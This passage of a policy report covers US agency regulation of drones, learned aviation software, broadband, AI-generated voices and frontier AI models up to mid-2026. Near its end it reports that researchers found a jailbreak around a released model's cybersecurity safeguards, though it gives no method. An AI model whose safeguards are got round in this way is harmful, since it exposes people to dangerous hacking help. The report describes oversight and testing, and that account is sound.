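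John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule in court without a lawyer and lost. He argued that the FAA had never regarded recreational models as aircraft. The agency replied that it had only been exercising enforcement discretion. Garland (2018), in *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, found no need to settle that dispute, because section 333 plainly authorised the rule. The end of *Chevron* does not weaken the decision, because the FAA had not asked for *Chevron* deference and the judges interpreted the statute themselves.

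### Registration of hobby drones

Taylor had won an earlier case over the registration of hobbyists' drones. Section 336 of the 2012 Act barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that a hobbyist flew within sight and under a community organisation's safety guidelines. In December 2015, the FAA nevertheless required hobbyists to register, pay $5, give their names and addresses and mark each drone with a number. Those who didn't register faced up to three years in prison. About 760,000 hobbyists had signed up by the time the court ruled, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*.

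The FAA argued that the statute had always required owners to register aircraft, and that it was only ending its earlier choice not to enforce this against hobbyists. Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, rejected this argument. The rule created a new registration system, with new fees and penalties, for people who had never had to deal with the agency. It was therefore a rule about model aircraft, which Congress had forbidden the FAA to make. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote. He accepted that registration might improve safety, but left it to Congress to decide whether to lift the ban.

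Congress did so on December 12, 2017, less than seven months later. A clause in the annual defence bill provided that the registration rule "shall be restored to effect", as quoted by Rupprecht Law, whose author had helped to challenge the rule. In 2018 Congress repealed section 336, though it kept lighter requirements for hobbyists.

Congress took nine years to reverse the FDA's defeat on tobacco. It restored the drone registration rule faster, in good part because the request was smaller. Restoring the rule took one sentence in a must-pass bill, and AUVSI, the main industry body, supported registration. Congress only had to approve a system that several hundred thousand people had already used without much trouble, whereas a tobacco statute had to settle how to regulate a hostile industry.

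### Remote identification and flights beyond sight

A registration number is of little use to a police officer watching a drone flown from a mile away. Congress told the FAA in 2016 to work on ways of identifying drones remotely, and in January 2021 the agency published a rule requiring most drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position and the position of the operator's controls. Tyler Brennan, who ran a shop for racing drones, argued that the rule amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), reasoning that people who fly drones in the open generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the drones' location. The judges left room for a later challenge if the authorities misuse the data. The FAA began enforcing the rule in March 2024.

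Flights beyond the operator's sight have taken longer. They matter most for deliveries, pipeline inspection and disaster relief, where a drone may need to cover dozens of miles. Operators still need an individual waiver for them, a requirement that suits emergencies badly, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, by the think tank CSIS. The FAA has run a series of trials, including a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020 and another that ended in 2025. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency announced a follow-up to study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

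The FAA began work on a general rule in 2021. In 2024 Congress ordered it to publish a proposal within four months and a final rule within 16 months after that. The agency missed the first deadline by almost a year and published the proposal, known as Part 108, on August 7, 2025. Under the proposal, companies would get a permit or certificate for a whole operation instead of a waiver, and manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA. An executive order had also set a deadline of February 1, 2026 for the final rule, which the agency missed (DroneXL, 2026).

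The main dispute is over which aircraft must yield. Drones must currently yield to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. The FAA reasons that a drone can easily pick up a radio signal but needs costly sensors to detect a silent aircraft. Yet the pilot of an old crop-spraying plane has little chance of seeing a small drone in time to avoid it, so the duty might have little practical effect. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to take more evidence on this.

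The FAA sent the final text of its Part 108 rule to the White House for review on July 10, 2026. The rule was still at the White House on December 3, four days before the statutory deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

### Why a trained network is hard to certify

Drones do not fit the FAA's rules for operating aircraft, and software that learns from examples does not fit its methods for checking how engineers design aircraft. The regulations for airliners and smaller planes require only that a system do its job and that its failures be rarer the more harm they could cause. These regulations do not rule out learning software, but it is difficult to prove that the software meets them.

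For conventional software, the aviation industry relies on a standard called DO-178C. Engineers classify the effect of a software failure on a five-level scale, from no effect on safety to catastrophe. The more serious the effect, the more evidence they must produce. Much of this evidence consists of links between requirements, code and tests.

Suppose a system must sound an alarm if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break this down into exact requirements, such as how often the program reads the altitude and what it does when a sensor fails, and programmers write code for each one. A reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement behind it, and any requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it. A line that serves no requirement counts as a defect, because nobody has considered what it might do.

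Now suppose the manufacturer wants a camera system that recognises runways. Engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, and training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The requirement might be to recognise a runway in haze from three miles away, but no particular weight corresponds to haze or to runways, so engineers can trace the requirement only to the network as a whole. The usual check that the tests have run all the code also becomes nearly useless, because a typical network does much the same arithmetic on every picture, and a single picture may run almost all of the code.

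More testing can't fully make up for this. Under FAA guidance, an airliner should have a catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A manufacturer that wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%, which happens when λT is about 3. For a limit of one in a billion, that means 3 billion hours without a failure, while all US airlines together fly roughly 20 million hours a year. For a less serious failure, with a limit of one in 100,000 hours, it means 300,000 hours, which a manufacturer might reach with a fleet of small aircraft and good simulators.

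Conventional software avoids this problem because certifiers rely more on a disciplined design process than on hours of testing. That process gives them much less assurance about a trained network. In its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which Congress had requested in 2018, the FAA found that existing practices took no account of how machine learning depends on data.

### Special conditions and industry standards

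The FAA has long written special conditions, which are extra requirements for a single design, when an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that existing standards do not adequately cover. Special conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules, and the FAA normally publishes them for comment.

The Boeing 787 shows the value and the weakness of special conditions. The FAA had no adequate rule for large lithium-ion batteries, so in 2007 it set special conditions requiring Boeing to prevent fires and contain dangerous gases. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries failed within ten days, and the FAA grounded the fleet for about three months. Special conditions had allowed a useful technology into service without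 a new general rule, but they depend on how well the agency and the manufacturer understand a new feature when neither has much experience of it.

Before the FAA issues special conditions, it and the individual applicant usually use issue papers to record the problems a project raises and agree how to resolve them. Issue papers suit a technology that changes from one project to the next, but they are not generally public, so a competitor may have to work through the same problem again.

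The FAA also relies on standards that industry committees write. It can announce that following a standard is an acceptable way to meet a regulation, as it has done for DO-178C, and an applicant may propose another way. A committee can revise its standard without the procedure that a legislative rule requires, and foreign regulators can adopt the same text. The risk is that companies write the standards they will have to meet. SAE G-34, an American committee, is working with its European counterpart on a standard for learned software, but the FAA could give no completion date when it set out its plans in 2024.

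### The 2024 roadmap

The FAA set out those plans in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024, a non-binding strategy. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for much of the new software, and wants to change methods only where they fail. It concedes that existing methods fail for tracing requirements, because a neural network's weights are often "inscrutable to human review" and engineers may not be able to identify how the network could fail.

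The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A manufacturer can test a learned system before it flies. If it later retrains the system on data from real flights, it must show that each new version is safe before installing it, which limits how often it can update the system. The runway detector would be a learned system. If it instead adjusted itself after every landing, nobody could check each version in advance, as with medical software that keeps learning separately at each hospital. The manufacturer would have to show that the learning process itself was safe, perhaps with continuous monitoring or repeated certification, and the FAA thinks this may require new regulations.

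The FAA has therefore made learning systems a low priority. In 2024 it thought agreed methods for learned systems whose failure could be very dangerous might be possible in three to five years. Until then, it wants companies to start with functions whose failure would have minor consequences, and with small drones and experimental aircraft, where society accepts more risk than on passenger flights.

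The FAA is also studying a different way to argue that a system is safe, which it developed with NASA. An applicant would have to show that the system's intended behaviour is the right one, that the system behaves as intended, and that anything else it does is harmless. The last is the hardest to show for a neural network. One practical answer is to have a simple, conventional program monitor the network's output and take over if that output goes outside safe limits. The FAA has asked why a manufacturer would not use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safety. A reasonable reply is that the backup may be safe but crude. For instance, it might abandon a landing in any uncertain situation, which protects the aircraft but makes the system much less useful.

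In the roadmap, the FAA planned to issue draft policies in late 2024 asking applicants to disclose any use of AI early, train its staff in 2025, and publish the first papers setting out settled policy for particular uses in early 2026. The agency gave no date for an advisory circular, the usual form for general guidance. It is unclear how closely the FAA has kept to this schedule. Speakers at an industry panel covered in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* still described the agency's method as incremental and organised around individual uses. One described an aircraft that detected an unexpected object on a taxiway and stopped without pilot action.

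### The European path

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked more from the general to the specific. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020, four years before the FAA, as AINonline's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) noted. It issued detailed guidance for machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024. In November 2025 it proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to align with the EU's AI Act, and took comments into early 2026.

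EASA classifies systems by how much they take over from people. At the lowest level, a system assists a human, at the middle level human and machine work as a team, and at the highest the machine acts largely on its own. EASA began with the lower levels. The FAA starts instead from what happens if the system fails, and it dislikes describing AI as a teammate. In its roadmap, it tells developers not to call AI a copilot, because a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may misjudge how it will fail, and because responsibility should stay with the company that designed the software.

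The FAA and EASA are both dealing first with systems that are fixed after training, leaving those that keep learning for later, and both scale their demands to the danger. But European developers have had detailed public guidance to design towards since 2021, while American developers have had to find out what the FAA wants in discussions about their own projects. EASA's approach is better for small companies, which cannot easily afford such discussions. The advantage of the FAA's approach is that its eventual guidance should reflect products it has examined. If EASA's early guidance turns out to require the wrong evidence, developers will have spent years producing it.

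### What the individual approvals taught

Most of the FAA's 5,541 drone exemptions came too late to shape the small drone rule it proposed in February 2015, including its decision to drop the pilot's licence requirement. The agency had granted only a few dozen by then, and the monthly total grew sharply only from March. The exemptions mainly gave companies legal permission to operate while the rulemaking continued. They are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests for the usual argument for case-by-case approval, which is that it lets an agency learn before it writes a general rule.

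The waivers under the 2016 rule probably taught the agency more. Operators most often asked to fly at night, and in 2021 the FAA changed the rule to allow this without a waiver if the drone has suitable lights and the operator has the right training. The FAA has also approved flights beyond the operator's sight since 2017, but these have not led to a rule as quickly. They could show whether one company's drones were reliable, but not what should happen when many companies' drones share the air with planes that don't broadcast their position. According to Ryan, a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for that problem.

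The cost of waiting is hard to measure. A 2007 proposal for a small-drone category took nine years to become a rule. When the FAA issued that rule in 2016, it quoted an industry estimate that the rule could add $82 billion to the economy over ten years. The estimate came from companies that stood to gain from a high figure, but even a tenth of it would be more than $800 million a year. A ban also works badly when anyone can buy the banned machine for $130. Many people flew for money anyway, and the ban mostly hurt the companies that obeyed it.

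The FAA has much firmer control over learned software, because nobody can quietly install an uncertified system in an airliner. Delay mostly keeps safety improvements out of the cockpit, such as a warning that would have stopped an aircraft from hitting something on a runway. Those losses are easy to overlook because nobody investigates an accident by asking which unapproved system might have prevented it. If the FAA approved a neural network that caused a crash, however, investigators would trace the crash back to that decision. That gives the agency a standing reason to be slow, although the 787 batteries show that its caution has some justification.

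### Drones and learned software on the four tests

Courts upheld the FAA's small drone rule and remote identification, where Congress had given the agency clear power, but struck down registration for hobbyists, where Congress had taken that power away. No court ruled on the 2007 notice, and the only judge who assessed it found that it was not binding. The FAA's approach to learned software has not been tested in court and may never be, since a manufacturer has little to gain from suing over one aircraft when it needs the FAA's approval for the next.

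The small drone rule has stayed in force through three changes of President and become less restrictive. Both parties have also pressed the FAA to allow flights beyond the pilot's sight. The AI roadmap has less support. It cites as its national framework President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But its central idea, that the existing safety regulations should apply to the new software, does not depend on the order and would probably be hard for a new administrator to replace.

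Congress has been unusually active on drones. It created the exemptions in 2012, restored registration in 2017, removed the bar on hobbyist rules in 2018 and set deadlines for flights beyond sight in 2024. Congress did not always side with the agency, as section 336 shows, but it corrected problems within a few years, sometimes within months. It has asked for research on learned software and has not needed to grant new powers.

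The FAA's timing on drones was poor. In 2007, when few civilians owned a drone, it had already identified the right category to regulate, small machines flown within sight, but it issued its rule only after hundreds of thousands of people owned one. It has missed every deadline that Congress or the President set for the rule on flights beyond sight, except the last, which is December 7, 2026. The FAA may be slow on learned software, but it is not too late, because the most dangerous uses cannot enter service until the agency is satisfied.

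## The FCC, data processing and the internet

The FAA has power over drones because they fly, but the FCC's power over a company depends on what kind of service the company sells. Title II of the Communications Act of 1934 governs common carriers, such as telephone companies, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms without favouring some customers, much as railways had to. When computers began to exchange information over telephone lines in the 1960s, the FCC had to decide whether the companies running them were common carriers too. Its answer lasted for decades, and Congress largely adopted it. The FCC reversed itself three times in under ten years on nearly the same question about broadband, until an appeals court decided the question itself.

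### The first inquiry

In 1965 Bunker-Ramo, a company that sent stock prices to brokers over leased lines, wanted to let brokers' offices send each other messages through its computer too. Western Union refused to supply the lines, arguing that the messaging was a communications service. If Western Union was right, any firm whose computer passed on messages might need the FCC's approval for the prices it charged.

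Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau, wanted to deal with such disputes before they multiplied. In an interview quoted on the website History of Computer Communications, he recalled thinking "for once let a regulatory agency be out in front". The FCC opened an inquiry in November 1966 and finished it in 1971. The agency left data processing unregulated and kept regulating communications. A large telephone company could sell data processing only through a separate company with its own accounts, staff and computers, so that telephone customers would not pay for the new business. A federal appeals court upheld most of these rules in 1973, but struck down restrictions that went beyond communications, such as a ban on the new company using its parent's name.

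Services that mixed communications and data processing, like Bunker-Ramo's, remained hard to classify. The FCC proposed to classify them by their main function, but that could change as customers used a service differently. By the mid-1970s telephone companies had computers inside their networks, and their customers had terminals that could process data.

### Basic and enhanced services

The FCC reopened the question in 1976. In its 1980 decision, known as Computer II, it classified services by what they did to the customer's information rather than by their main purpose. A "basic" service moves information without changing it. An "enhanced" service uses a computer to alter the information, supply different information, or let the customer interact with stored information. Title II applied only to basic services.

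Suppose a family in 1995 pays a small local company for internet access. Their modem dials the company's number, and the telephone company carries the signals unchanged, which is a basic service. The internet company's computers store the family's email and fetch web pages, which is an enhanced service. The internet company therefore needs no permission to open or set its prices, but the telephone company must connect the call as it would any other. If the telephone company wants to sell email itself, it must let rivals buy the underlying transmission on the same terms. In 1983 the FCC had decided that providers of enhanced services would pay ordinary business telephone rates, not the per-minute charges that long-distance carriers paid, which helped internet companies sell access for a flat monthly fee.

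This distinction worked because the FCC regulated the part of the system where customers had little choice and left the competitive part alone. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in 1982, two years before *Chevron*, accepting that enhanced services were not common carriage and that the FCC could leave them unregulated.

The third inquiry, Computer III, began in 1985. The FCC kept the distinction but thought that requiring separate companies cost too much, partly because it prevented telephone companies from offering services such as voicemail efficiently from their own switches. In 1986 it decided to rely on accounting rules and equal access to the network instead. A federal appeals court in California rejected the change in 1990 because the FCC had not shown that the telephone companies were now less able to subsidise new services with telephone revenue. It also held that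 the FCC had gone too far in overriding state regulation. In 1994 the same court accepted a narrower override, but again sent back the decision to drop the separate companies, because the FCC had weakened its equal-access requirements without explaining why they still gave rivals enough protection.

Congress adopted the distinction in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 under new names. It called transmission sold to the public a "telecommunications service" and made its providers common carriers. The other category became an "information service", with a definition taken mostly from the court decree that broke up AT&T in the 1980s. Robert Cannon, a lawyer at the FCC, concluded in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (2003) that the agency's decisions contributed to the internet's success.

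### One company selling both

With dial-up access, one company usually carried the signals and another processed them. A broadband company does both, selling a fast connection together with services such as looking up web addresses and keeping copies of popular pages. Computer II required companies that combined the two to offer the transmission separately. The FCC applied that rule to broadband over telephone lines, but in 2002 it declined to apply it to cable broadband, which it classified as purely an information service.

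Brand X, a small internet provider in California, wanted to use cable companies' lines the way its competitors used telephone lines. The dispute depended on whether a cable company was "offering" transmission when it sold internet access. The FCC said it was not. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices in 2005, compared the service to a car, since a dealer sells cars and would not normally say that it offers engines. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria that delivers does offer delivery, even if customers cannot buy delivery without the pizza. Thomas found the word ambiguous, so under *Chevron* the Court had to accept the FCC's reading if it was reasonable, even if another reading was better. He added that the FCC could change its reading later if it gave adequate reasons. In August 2005 the FCC stopped requiring telephone companies to offer their broadband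 transmission separately.

The FCC soon wanted some of its power back. Comcast had secretly slowed its customers' file-sharing traffic, and supporters of net neutrality argued that broadband companies should not block or slow lawful websites or charge them for faster delivery. In 2010 and 2014, the appeals court in Washington rejected the FCC's attempts to enforce net neutrality without Title II. In the second case, it held that the FCC could not impose common carrier duties on companies it had classified as something else. To keep strong net neutrality rules, the FCC had to change that classification.

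| FCC order | President | Classification of broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Bush | Information service | Upheld, 2005 |
| 2015 | Obama | Telecommunications service | Upheld, 2016 |
| 2017 | Trump | Information service | Mostly upheld, 2019 |
| 2024 | Biden | Telecommunications service | Struck down, 2025 |

The FCC adopted each of the last three orders by a vote of three to two along party lines. The appeals court in Washington could uphold both the 2015 and 2017 orders because it asked only whether the statute permitted the FCC's classification of broadband, and the Supreme Court had already held in *Brand X* that the text was ambiguous. Companies planning to spend billions on networks, and websites that depended on those networks, therefore had to guess who would win the next election to predict which rules would apply.

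### The ruling of January 2025

*Loper Bright* came two months after the 2024 order. A three-judge Sixth Circuit panel then held in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) that broadband was an information service under the best reading of the 1996 Act. The Act's definition covers "the offering of a capability" for acquiring or using information, and the judges thought that a company connecting its customers to websites plainly offers that. They wrote that *Loper Bright* let them "end the FCC's vacillations".

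The industry groups that sued had also argued that *Brand X* required this result. The judges disagreed because *Loper Bright* had preserved only earlier rulings on "specific agency actions", and the 2024 order was a new action. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that, for other agencies too, a ruling that upheld an order under *Chevron* may protect that order but not a new one based on the same legal theory.

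The statutory text left room for dispute. Supporters of the 2024 order objected that a telephone also lets people acquire information, for example by calling a bank to ask for a balance. The judges answered that a telephone company merely transmits what the speakers create. But a broadband company mostly transmits what websites create, so that answer doesn't distinguish the two very well. Another part of the 1996 Act supports the ruling better, because it uses the term "information service" in a definition that includes services providing access to the internet.

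The FCC's past positions also counted against it. An appeals judge who voted in August 2024 to suspend the order noted that the opposite reading had been in place for all but three of the previous 28 years. That overstates the FCC's consistency, since until 2005 it regulated the transmission part of telephone companies' broadband. Still, the FCC could not point to a long-held interpretation, which would have carried more weight under *Loper Bright*.

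The full appeals court refused to rehear the case in March 2025, and that August the public interest groups defending the rules decided not to seek Supreme Court review, according to Law360. A later FCC majority could still adopt a similar order and hope that a different appeals court hears the case. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*, expects appeals courts to disagree more often now that each must find the best reading of a statute for itself. But the FCC can no longer expect to win simply because the statute is unclear.

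The ruling also gave states more room. Federal appeals courts have held that the FCC cannot override state law where it has no power to regulate, so California's net neutrality law remains in force. New York requires providers to offer poor households a cheap plan. The industry had wanted broadband to escape federal regulation, but in 2026 a cable industry group was urging the FCC to stop states from regulating broadband prices, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*.

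### Artificial voices

The FCC's first important decision on AI interpreted the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which bans most calls to mobile phones, and many to homes, that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. In November 2023 the FCC opened an inquiry into how the act applied to AI. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. On February 8 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the act.

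The FCC used a declaratory ruling, an order that states how existing law applies, so it did not need to propose a new rule, and the ruling took effect at once. People who receive an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, and state attorneys general can sue too. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million, but under a different law, which forbids callers to disguise their number to deceive people.

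In June 2025 the Supreme Court weakened the FCC's rulings on what statutes mean. McLaughlin Chiropractic had sued the drug distributor McKesson over unwanted fax advertisements under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The FCC then ruled that the act did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial judge thought he had to follow that ruling. Many courts had taken the same view because a separate statute sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts, normally within 60 days. The justices held, six to three, that a trial judge in a lawsuit between private parties must interpret the act independently, giving the agency's view only appropriate respect. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that people who rely on an agency's ruling would now face challenges to it years later.

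A company sued over an AI-generated call can therefore argue that the FCC was wrong. It would probably lose if a machine produced the whole voice, since such a voice is "artificial" on any ordinary reading. The case is harder if a call centre worker speaks through software that changes their accent, and judges could disagree about it.

The same decision limits the FCC's ability to relax the law. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The act lets the FCC exempt some calls, and an exemption within the act's limits should protect callers. A new reading of "artificial" would protect them much less, because a judge could reject it.

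### The disclosure standard

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws told the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. When asked whether agencies like his could override state AI laws, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported.

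The FCC's deadline falls 90 days after the Commerce Department identifies the state laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Commerce had missed its March 11, 2026 deadline and still not published its list by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding since. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House legislative framework and the FTC's proposed statement on accuracy.

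The FCC had already raised the subject in September 2025, in an inquiry into state and local obstacles to building wired networks. In one paragraph, it asked whether state AI laws might prevent companies from providing telecommunications services, which would let the FCC override them under section 253 of the Communications Act. Some trade groups supported the inquiry. California's attorney general and 23 others replied that the idea went far beyond the FCC's authority and was too vague to comment on properly (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). A law requiring AI developers to publish their safety plans, for example, seems unlikely to prevent companies from laying cable.

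Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, could find no statute that would support a mandatory standard. He pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that the FCC had never claimed significant power over AI development, and that even Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, considered the attempt futile. The *Loper Bright* and major questions decisions make it even harder to stretch an old statute this far.

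The FCC's position on broadband weakens its case further. A chatbot processes and supplies information, so if it fits either category in the 1996 Act, it is an information service, which the FCC can barely regulate. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* argues that AI no longer qualifies even as an information service, because such a service must operate "via telecommunications" and broadband is now an information service itself. That argument may be wrong, since the Act treats transmission as "telecommunications" even when nobody sells it separately. Either way, the FCC cannot stop California from regulating broadband, so it is unlikely to be able to stop the state from regulating AI developers.

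### Data processing, broadband and AI on the four tests

Courts upheld the FCC's distinction between basic and enhanced services but twice rejected parts of Computer III. They also upheld three of the four broadband orders, though under Chevron deference, which the Supreme Court has since overruled. The only court to decide for itself how the law classifies broadband struck down the fourth. The Supreme Court has not reviewed the FCC's ruling on AI voices.

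The 1980 distinction lasted through every change of President until Congress wrote it into law. It had little to do with party politics, and both telephone companies and computer firms gained something from it. The FCC reclassified broadband under each of the last three Presidents to take office before the court ruled. All five commissioners supported the ruling on AI voices, so it has a better chance of lasting, although the FCC may now allow more exceptions.

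In 1996 Congress wrote into statute the distinction the FCC had drawn in 1980. Congress has not settled the argument over broadband. The Senate voted in 2018 to restore the 2015 rules, and the House did the same in 2019, but neither chamber acted on the other's measure. The White House has also failed to persuade Congress to displace state AI laws.

The FCC drew its first line between regulated and unregulated services in 1971, when few people outside large organisations used a computer, and its second before the public could buy internet access. It ruled on AI voices 18 days after the New Hampshire calls. In 2005 it gave up its best-established power over broadband, before it had any net neutrality rules to replace it, and over the next twenty years it went back and forth on whether to reclaim it.

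## The Commerce Department and frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

The FCC found almost nothing in its statute that applied to AI developers. The Commerce Department had more to work with, although Congress had written none of it for AI models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides what American companies may export. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and technical standards but cannot make anyone follow them. From 2023 the government used both, along with a Korean War statute on military supplies, to learn about frontier models. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide.

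### Encryption, reporting and model weights

The closest precedent is encryption. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled strong encryption software as a munition. American companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer, so Netscape offered foreigners a weaker version of its web browser. In 1995 a French student broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, and Commerce allowed longer keys if companies promised to build in a way for the government to recover the keys. Foreign companies meanwhile sold strong encryption of their own. Daniel Bernstein, who as a graduate student had wanted to publish encryption code, persuaded an appeals court panel in 1999 that the controls violated the First Amendment, but the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear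 the case. Commerce lifted most of the controls in January 2000, before the court could decide. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that customers could download and copy encryption software, whereas many AI developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell only access.

The first federal duty on frontier developers required them only to report. President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President gather information about industries that matter to national defence. A developer had to tell Commerce if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, how it protected the model from theft, and how the model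 did in safety tests. Reaching that number would take 20,000 chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, about 58 days. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Critics thought a statute about military supplies was a poor basis for supervising commercial software, but no court considered the point. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois, and BIS never finished the rule.

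BIS had also used its main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In the last days of the Biden administration it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly rationed exports of advanced chips. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt. Congress has excused export controls from the usual notice and comment, so BIS could issue the rule first and take comments afterwards.

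Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the control on weights as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce had no working rule on models to apply when it wanted to restrict one a year later.

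### Voluntary testing

After the 2023 order, Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year its staff and their British counterparts tested a model from each company before release. The institute could share its findings with the companies but could not delay a release.

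In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a stronger focus on national security. CAISI signed more agreements in May 2026, and by the end of that month it had agreements with five frontier developers, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The agreements gave a few federal employees direct experience with unreleased models, which the FTC and the FCC lacked. But a developer could stop cooperating at any time, and nobody had decided what should happen if the tests found something alarming.

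### The executive order of June 2, 2026

That question became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems. The White House drafted an order in response. The President cancelled a signing event planned for May 21 because he disliked the text, and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. He signed a new version without ceremony on June 2.

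The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. Commerce had only a consulting role, through the head of NIST.

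Under the order, the period of government access can last up to 30 days and comes before release to the other trusted partners. People often describe it as 30 days before public release, but the public might wait considerably longer.

The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) noted this limit but thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. The limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, such as Commerce's statutory power to require export licences. A third clause prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order.

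### From release to withdrawal, June 9 to July 1

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

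Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick gave no reasons and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m. The shutdown also interrupted the UK AI Security Institute's testing of the models.

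On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

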